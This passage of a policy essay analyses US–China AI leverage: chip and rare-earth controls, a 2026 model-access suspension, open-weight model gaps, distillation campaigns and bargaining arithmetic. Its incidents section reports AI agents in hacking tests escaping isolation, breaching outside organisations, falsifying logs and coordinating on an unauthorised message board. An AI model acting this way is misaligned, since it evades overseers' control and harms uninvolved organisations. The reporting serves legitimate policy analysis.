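The condition above explains why this happened so fast. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, and new mines and refineries outside China take years to build, so both *c* and *T* were large for the United States. China wanted access to software it had been buying until May, and restoring that access was a fairly small concession for Washington. Chinese chip designers were in a similar position to the factories, since few other companies sell comparable software.

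It is less clear that the H20 was part of the trade. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington would license sales again. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, suggested that this was a concession in return for magnets. Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate after the London talks that there was no such exchange, though he later called the lifting of chip restrictions part of a mosaic. Officials also began to say that they had always intended the April ban as a bargaining chip, which Rhodium Group notes they had not said before.

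Nvidia's losses may explain the decision as much as China's pressure does. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House four days before the announcement, and officials then repeated the company's argument that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In the formula's terms, the sender's losses fell on one powerful firm with access to the president. A government that wants to hold a chip control in reserve for a negotiation over AI safety would have to resist the same lobbying throughout the talks.

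In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The controls closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which bears out Farrell and Newman's expectation that targets would try to turn such methods against the states that invented them. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licensing it had introduced in April. The United States also suspended, for a year, a rule extending its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

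Each government gave up only a measure it had just adopted. The truce contained nothing on AI safety, but it showed that each side could make a long cut-off very expensive for the other. This limits how far either can use its chokepoints to force the other to accept data-centre inspections or caps on training.

### The H200 offer and the November 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Licensing began in January 2026, but few Chinese orders followed. The United States made the only concession and got neither a safety commitment nor much revenue in return.

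In July 2025, Lutnick said the aim of such sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Rhodium Group predicted at the time that this would fail. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's products, mainly because its programming software is much easier to use than Huawei's. But three years of controls had taught them and their government that Washington could stop the supply again, which is an example of the problem of lasting relief. Beijing also had ways to push developers toward domestic chips, such as energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred the H20. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, chip controls did not come up. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting the controls lifted.

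On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use data centres abroad to rent chips that they could not import, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of raw computing capacity. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and is far below what a frontier developer uses for training.

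The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres. A centre needs a license to start renting them to a Chinese firm on this scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses because American officials think too many are diverted there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

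China made no concessions over the rule, and the United States attached no AI safety demands to it. Much of the pressure for the rule was domestic. Huang had resigned a few days earlier amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer that several US agencies suspected of smuggling technology to China. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell was asking why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so Washington evidently did not hold it back to trade at the meeting.

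Washington could still offer export licenses later in return for safety commitments, and such an offer would be easy to administer. BIS will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports, so it can become more or less generous without writing a new rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS wrote the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary also negotiates with China.

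The November rule also gives the United States a panopticon effect. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. American-owned recipients in the five named countries are exempt from the license requirement but must report monthly. Washington will therefore learn a good deal about who rents large amounts of American computing power abroad. An agreement to limit training runs would need similar information, but Beijing would have no reason to accept these records as verification because they go only to the US government and leave out Chinese-made chips.

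### Do the controls hold China back?

The leverage left in the chip controls depends on how far China is from replacing what it cannot buy. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China had 15 percent. China's share probably understates the computing power Chinese companies could use, since they were also renting it abroad.

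Estimates of China's own chip production varied widely. American government sources put Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. By July 2025, Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million chips of its newest type, Blackwell. Even the higher Huawei figure was less than a fifth of that. It also included parts that two little-known Chinese firms had bought for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which did not know they were for Huawei. China could not count on repeating that purchase, so the lower figure probably better reflects what it could make by itself.

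The gap between the best models is much smaller, about eight months by McGuire's estimate. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Rhodium Group thinks that verdict was premature, partly because DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could no longer legally buy. A chip shortage also affects how many people can use a model more than it affects the model's quality. A company with a few thousand good chips can train an impressive model but may be unable to serve it to a whole economy.

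There is also evidence that controls speed up China's development of substitutes. In 2018, four years before the main controls, the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, which Farrell and Newman say led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. A Chinese state fund for the chip industry, now in its third round, targets the stages where China is weakest, including chip design and the machines that print circuits. Rhodium Group says the 2022 controls greatly sped up China's drive for self-reliance.

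China was trying to replace American chips before October 2022 and would have continued without the export controls, though perhaps more slowly. Loosening the controls does not restore its old dependence on American chips. Rhodium Group points out that if Washington allows better chips into China whenever Huawei improves, Beijing has an extra reason to support Huawei, because each advance also brings in better American chips. Faster substitution is therefore a stronger argument against having imposed the controls than for lifting them now.

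Chinese companies bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips, yet Washington still needed the November rule to stop them from renting similar chips abroad. This is probably because Beijing can discourage imports more easily than rentals in Malaysia. If so, the low H200 sales are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants than of whether Chinese chips are good enough.

On balance, the controls have probably slowed China, limiting how much AI it can run more than how good its best models are. That doesn't mean they could secure a safety agreement. China's wait for a substitute is getting shorter, which reduces American leverage, but China also loses more from each year without enough computing power as AI becomes more useful. If the yearly loss *c* rose from 10 to 20 while the wait *T* fell from three years to one and a half, their product would still be 30. But a government that regards dependence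 on its main rival as a security threat will be very reluctant to make a concession under that rival's pressure, especially one that lets in inspectors.

### Access to models

Controlling who may use a finished model is a newer form of leverage. The Biden administration moved toward this in January 2025 by putting the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

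In between, it used its export powers more drastically. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, a leading American developer, received an order on 12 June 2026. The order required it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Tech Policy Press reports that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably determine users' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

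Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, including hacking, while Mythos 5 was a restricted version with some of those safeguards removed. As Anthropic understood it, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has a lot of money at stake, but it also says the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

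The restrictions lasted eighteen days. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the US government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in the last week of June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) confirms that access returned worldwide. Neither side explained what had changed technically. A few days earlier, Lutnick had written to Anthropic that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of models.

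This is the only episode in the record in which pressure through export controls was directly about AI safety, but Washington applied it to an American company and asked nothing of any foreign government. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The episode also suggests that Farrell and Newman's 2019 judgement no longer holds for AI, since Washington now has a legal tool for making a technology company cut off users abroad, and the company complied within hours.

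Access to models has some advantages over chips as a bargaining tool. Sellers struggle to recover chips once they have been exported, but a developer can cut off access to a model in an afternoon and restore it just as quickly. The developer can also see how customers use the model. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to detect attacks, and a government with legal access to such records would have another panopticon.

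But customers can usually find a substitute quickly. Most who lost Fable 5 could switch to another American model the same day, with some loss of quality and some work to rebuild their software. A ban on one model therefore puts little pressure on a foreign government, and a ban on all American models would cost their developers a large part of their income. China is the hardest country to pressure this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models there. The countries that depend on American models are mostly allies and neutral states.

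Those are also the countries whose cooperation Washington needs for its chip controls. The June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, and a ban on all foreign nationals would shut out such testers. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to American power over networks was that allies would build their own, since they control important hubs and could create others. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that foreign partners may come to distrust American AI technology if Washington politicises its relations with the laboratories. Some of them already want their own AI systems, and they can start by downloading an open-weight model, which they can keep running whatever Washington later decides about access to closed models.

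## Transnational power: companies, open models and risks no state controls alone

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither its developer nor the developer's government can take it back. Armed force is of little use against copies on private computers in dozens of countries, and a government with a large market can't use access to it as leverage over a criminal who sells nothing there. Threats also can't deter an attack that no government ordered, such as when an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack.

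*Technology is driving another global power shift* (Nye, 2020) warned against treating big technology firms as instruments of their home countries. Russia used Facebook, Google and Twitter to influence the 2016 US election, even though many people saw these companies as American assets. The United States is home to the leading AI developers, but this does not give it control over everything others do with their models.

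### How far open models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a broken safeguard or withdraw the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without undoing its training, simply by trying again a few times.

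Restrictions on closed models therefore work only until an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that this takes four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if the data cannot rule that out. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

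Open models may lag the best closed models by more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, though it describes its data as imperfect.

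For AI safety negotiations, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the average gap across all abilities. AISI measured this gap for hacking. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about twenty hours, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

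Later evidence makes that trend less certain. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then together tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since the summer, but about half a year is a reasonable working estimate.

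### What half a year allows

A restriction on a new AI ability can keep it out of general circulation only from when governments agree on the restriction until open models match the ability. If open models take six months to match a closed model and governments take four months to agree, the restriction works for two months. If the talks take longer than six months, it comes too late. A treaty that names particular models or abilities will usually be out of date before it takes effect.

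Governments would do better to agree in advance to restrict access to every new closed model above some level of danger. Such a standing rule would always cover roughly the latest half-year of progress. It would not permanently stop any ability from spreading, but it would give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. AISI similarly sees the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses first.

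They would have to work fast. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

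The gap also depends on whether companies publish their models, which governments can influence. GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies. Beijing could probably lengthen the gap a good deal by telling a few firms to keep their best models closed, while Washington has no comparable power over them. This gives China leverage that does not show up in a comparison of chips or warheads. But Beijing can use this leverage only before a release, because afterwards it has no more control over the model than anyone else.

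### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors may be able to copy some of a model's abilities even if its developer never publishes the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it to another company's model by posing as an ordinary customer and asking many questions.

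In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts, which sent many versions of the same request and sometimes shared payment methods. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

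Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute and supports chip controls, which it argues look less effective than they are because of copying. But the US government has since made the same accusation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns. It named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms on this pretext (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

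It is unclear how much of China's AI progress comes from copying US models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data.

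Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, thinks copied abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. Distillation can therefore help developers follow the leader closely, but they probably won't overtake it that way.

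Governments have done little so far to stop companies from copying AI models through distillation. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, NDTV reports, and the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls on Washington to put the Chinese companies involved on its trade blacklist. Washington had not done so as of October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has made it harder to extract its models' reasoning. A blacklist might deter some copying, but only the developers and the cloud companies that resell their models can detect it as it happens.

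### What the companies know and can switch off

Governments depend on developers for much more than detecting copying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for hidden security flaws, making the model harder to trick, monitoring what customers ask for, and giving the government a model to test before release. A state can order a company to do these things, but it will struggle to do them itself or to tell whether the company has done them well.

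Ball proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. One weakness is that a company that faces fewer lawsuits may take less care. But the proposal reflects the companies' bargaining position, because it offers them a legal benefit in return for showing that they had met a higher standard of care.

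A state that sees AI companies as a source of national power will also hesitate to restrain them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds this view of AI companies in official policy in both the United States and China. The paper draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that governments had lost authority to markets and large corporations.

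However, the companies' leverage comes more from what they know than from any ability to disobey governments. Anthropic controlled whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available, but it still obeyed the US government's order.

Governments have to rely on the company to learn about a closed model, but any government can test a published open model without asking the developer. This allowed the United States and Britain to study Chinese models that Beijing never offered them for inspection. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the best closed American models. China can learn much less about an unreleased American model. Governments can therefore learn the most about open models, which they can no longer control once they are published.

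The researchers and engineers who build the models have some leverage because few people can do their work. Reis gives the example of Google employees who in 2018 pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. In July 2026, AI company employees addressed the pace of AI development in a letter. Such a letter also carries weight because its signatories know the technology. A foreign government that wants restraint may find that its rival's researchers are asking for it too. But the signatories do not decide when a training run starts, and Reis acknowledges that resistance among AI workers seems to have weakened in recent years.

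Unlike a letter from employees, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the consent of company leaders. But it is voluntary, so a company can drop a commitment it later finds too expensive, and Washington can't guarantee to Beijing, or to anyone else, that American companies will keep their commitments. An earlier voluntary arrangement, under which the White House reviews certain closed models for cyber risks, reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

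The lack of a legal duty to report incidents is probably the most serious problem for an international agreement, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US–China incident channel would first require both governments to make their major AI companies report serious incidents.

### The incidents of 2026

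An incident in July 2026 showed how much depends on such reports. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

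METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, gave a fuller account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

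OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lets readers reconstruct the timeline. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Hugging Face is based in New York, so a case from Australia shows harm to another country more clearly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal. VOA reports that Australia announced this only after the Hugging Face attack, so the public heard nothing for at least the rest of June and the first part of July. Australia is an American ally with close intelligence ties to Washington, but neither its alliance nor its trade with the United States could prevent this kind of accident.

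OpenAI was not the only company involved. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Hansen adds that Meta's models had also hacked an outside organisation.

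All these cases involve American companies. Chinese laboratories may contain their agents better, they may have less capable agents, or they and their government may disclose less. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and this matters to a government deciding how much to trust a partner that reports no incidents.

### Power over others and power with others

Nye's 2020 article contrasts power over others with power with others, which is the ability to reach a goal together that neither side could reach alone. In his example, the United States benefits if China becomes better at using energy efficiently, because China then emits less carbon dioxide. A government that thinks only of power over others would overlook that benefit.

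He did not think this applied everywhere. The US Navy could do much by itself to protect freedom of navigation, and the US central bank could lend to others in a financial crisis. But he quoted the technology expert Richard Danzig's view that AI systems, pathogens and computer viruses accidentally released abroad "could become as much our problem as theirs". Danzig wanted agreed reporting systems and common emergency plans for risks like these.

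Containing agents during tests fits this description well. If an American company found a better way to isolate its agents and shared it with a Chinese one, both countries would be less likely to suffer an accidental attack. The Chinese company would also have its own reason to use the method, since OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's systems as well as other people's. Neither government would need to threaten or pay the other. Sharing would need limits, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone who wanted them to escape. Ball also points out that American companies risk breaking competition law if they share safety information directly with one another, so they may need a government or another third party in between.

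### Does shared exposure make agreement easier?

Governments could seemingly settle these issues one at a time, without bringing in arms or trade. An accident in either government's laboratories can harm the other, and both are worse off without an agreement to warn each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that incidents are either research accidents or deliberate attacks. The case for cooperation is much stronger for accidents, because neither government wants them.

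But states are not equally exposed. All the known incidents of 2026 began at American companies, so under an agreement to report such incidents, the United States would at first have to make most of the admissions and China would receive most of the warnings. Australia is in a weaker position than either, because other countries' AI agents can harm it but it has no frontier developer whose accidents it could offer to report in return. A country with few computerised hospitals and power grids may see little reason to spend effort on the problem.

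This unevenness probably matters less for warnings than for more demanding commitments. If a company lets an agent loose in a foreign hospital's network, it will usually be found out, as the Hugging Face case suggests. Admitting the accident early therefore does its government little harm beyond embarrassment, and may keep it from looking like an attack. If the agreement also required American companies to slow their tests, the United States would be giving up something valuable mostly for the benefit of others, and would have reason to ask for something in return.

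Open models are a harder problem because one side may gain from what worries the other. A Chinese company that publishes a strong model wins users around the world and makes them less dependent on American suppliers. The release also helps the Chinese government, which wants small, cheap AI systems throughout Chinese industry, according to NDTV. Open models weaken any leverage Washington gets from controlling access to closed ones. American officials and companies see the same release as both a tool for criminals and a source of competition. When they ask China to hold models back, Beijing can easily suspect that they are using safety as a pretext to limit competition. Its Commerce Ministry similarly described the American complaints about copying as an attempt to keep a monopoly and suppress competitors.

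Not everyone outside China regards open models as a danger. During the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself against American agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A group that extorts money from hospitals can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can respond. Papadatos's argument seems stronger for institutions with old software and few security staff, while Delangue's seems stronger for technology companies. A blanket ban on publishing powerful models would therefore take a useful tool from defenders as well as criminals.

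China's interests could change as open models become more dangerous. Criminals can use a published Chinese model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and neither government can recall it. At some level of capability, the harm within China would outweigh the commercial and political gain, and the two governments could then agree on a limit for the same reason that they both want to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing in the public record shows that Beijing thinks open models have reached that level. Until Beijing does, Washington could seek warnings and shared containment methods separately, but it would probably have to offer China something in exchange for holding back a release.

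## Bargaining over one issue or several: the arithmetic

If Washington offered Beijing something in exchange for holding back an open model, it would be using issue linkage. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1970s whether such offers make agreement more likely. They mostly studied trade and pollution, but their reasoning applies to any governments that can gain or lose from a deal.

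Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-publicised cases of linkage in their day, a country that dominated one field, or held a veto there, was trying to extend that power into other fields. They drew attention to a second motive, mutual gain. Governments can trade concessions for the same reason people trade goods, each giving up what it values less for what it values more.

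In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), Sebenius treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy an existing zone, or give one side an advantage at the other's expense. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too, so adding issues does not always help.

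### A package that works when its parts fail

In this example, a state that leads in AI and a rival that follows it consider two proposals. Under the testing proposal, the follower lets outsiders test its most capable models before release. The leader gains 4 because it is safer, and the follower loses 1 because testing delays its products and exposes some secrets. Under the chip proposal, the leader sells the follower advanced chips that it now withholds. The follower gains 5, while the leader loses 2 because the harm to its lead outweighs the income. Each side gets 0 if there is no deal. These numbers, and those in the variations that follow, are illustrative.

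| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | +4 | −1 |
| Chips alone | −2 | +5 |
| Testing and chips | +2 | +4 |
| Testing and chips, if the leader puts its lost lead at −5 | −1 | +4 |

The follower rejects testing alone and the leader rejects selling chips alone, but both gain from the package. They can reach this deal even if, as Baldwin objects, politics has no common unit of value. Each government only has to prefer the package to no deal, and the two do not have to agree on what a test is worth in chips.

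Testing would produce a total gain of 3 even by itself, but it fails because the follower would lose 1 while the leader gained 4. The leader could fix this by paying the follower 2, which would leave the leader with +2 and the follower with +1. But governments seldom pay one another for concessions, and few legislatures would vote to send cash to a rival. Tollison and Willett, as Vaaßen summarises them, saw linkage as a way around this kind of obstacle when side payments are unavailable. Chips also work better than money in this example, because the leader loses 2 and the follower gains 5.

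Whether the leader accepts the package depends heavily on how much it values its lead. If it puts the loss at 5 instead of 2, it ends up with −1 and refuses. The two states together would still gain 3, so another concession might make the deal acceptable. If the follower also promised to keep its most dangerous models closed, which loses it 2 and gains the leader 2, the leader would get +1 and the follower +2. But a government that expects its lead in AI to decide the whole contest will value it far above anything its rival can offer, so adding issues will not produce a deal.

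### Should the easy issue wait for the hard ones?

Incident warnings are another issue, worth 1 to each side, so both would accept them alone. The two governments could agree on warnings immediately and negotiate the package separately, or they could include warnings in the package.

Suppose the package has a 40 percent chance of success. If warnings are separate, the leader can expect 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 and the follower 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. If warnings depend on the package, the leader can expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the follower 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Both do worse because the gain from warnings, which was certain, now depends on the package, and the package is no more likely to succeed.

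Tying in the warnings pays only if it makes the package more likely to succeed. Let *w* be the value of the warnings to a government, *g* its gain from the package, and *p* the chance that the package succeeds on its own. The chance of success with warnings tied in, *q*, must satisfy

*q* > (*w* + *p* × *g*) / (*w* + *g*)

This works out at 60 percent for the leader and 52 percent for the follower. If tying the issues would raise the chance to 55 percent, the follower would want to tie them and the leader would not. The government with more to gain from the package will accept a greater risk to the warnings. Governments may therefore have to bargain over whether to tie the issues before they can negotiate them. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2003) ask when players would vote for linkage before the talks begin. They point out that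 the answer is not obvious even if linkage would get more countries to cooperate.

Tying the issues together might raise the chance of success by giving leaders something popular to announce along with an unpopular concession. It could also lower that chance, since anyone who objects to chip sales would now have a reason to oppose warnings. The calculation also leaves out time. If the package takes three years to negotiate, tying in the warnings means three years of accidents without them, even if the talks eventually succeed.

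The follower can also use warnings for the less generous motive that Tollison and Willett described. Suppose a run of accidents raises the value of warnings to the leader from 1 to 3. The follower then refuses to exchange warnings unless it also gets chips, and offers no testing in return. The leader would get 3 − 2 = +1 by accepting, which is better than the 0 from no deal but worse than the 3 from exchanging warnings alone. The follower would get 6 instead of 1. But if the follower carried out its threat, it would lose its own benefit from warnings, so the leader has some reason to doubt that it would.

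### Who moves first

The package can fail even after both sides have agreed to it. If the leader delivers all the chips first, the follower already has its 5 and would lose 1 by letting in the testers. If the testing comes first, the leader already has its 4 and would lose 2 by selling the chips. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that the party that moves first in any such exchange risks being exploited, so it has to trust the other.

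Small steps reduce the risk. If the two states divide the exchange into ten equal parts and the leader goes first each time, it never risks more than a tenth of its loss from the chips, or 0.2. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a related process in which players make binding promises of payment before they act. Large promises can prevent the best overall outcome. In one example, two drivers head toward each other, and the best outcome overall is for the first to swerve and the second to go straight. But if the first driver promises to pay the second an enormous sum if that happens, swerving becomes too expensive for the first driver, and the second has to swerve instead. A government could do something similar by making a concession so damaging to itself at home that its rival stopped asking for it.

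Geffner and his co-authors prove that players can avoid this problem in nearly all games by limiting how much they promise in each round and continuing only if everyone agrees. In another example, one player would gain 10 from a joint project and the other would lose 3. The winner promises the loser 1 at a time, six times, which leaves them with 4 and 3. Either can stop after any round and return to the original situation, where both get nothing. Geffner and his co-authors compare this to disarmament in stages, although governments, unlike the players, can break a promise once they have made it.

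Without binding promises, even small steps are safe only while both governments expect another exchange to follow. The government that moves second in the final exchange can take what the other has delivered and give nothing back. If both know which exchange is the last, the one before it is also at risk, and so on back to the first.

### Pooled enforcement

The package of tests and chips is an example of negotiation linkage, in which governments settle several issues in one bargain. The term comes from a 2016 classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi, which Vaaßen describes. Enforcement linkage comes later, when a government responds to cheating on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised Ecuador to ignore some of its intellectual property obligations toward the European Union in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas.

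Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, uses that case to introduce a model of agreements that no court can enforce. A government keeps such an agreement only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain. Let *G* be its gain from cheating once, *V* the value of cooperation to it in each round, and *d* the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. If the other side responds by ending cooperation for good, the cheater loses *V* in every later round. Those losses are worth *V* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) today, which equals *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation therefore holds if

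*G* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *V*

Suppose *d* is 0.5, so that *d*/(1 − *d*) is 1, and two rival states have two agreements. One is a cap on training runs. Cheating on the cap brings 3, and cooperation is worth 2 a round. The other is a supply truce, under which one state keeps selling chips and the other keeps selling rare earths. Cheating on the truce brings 1, and cooperation is worth 3 a round. For simplicity, the numbers are the same for both states.

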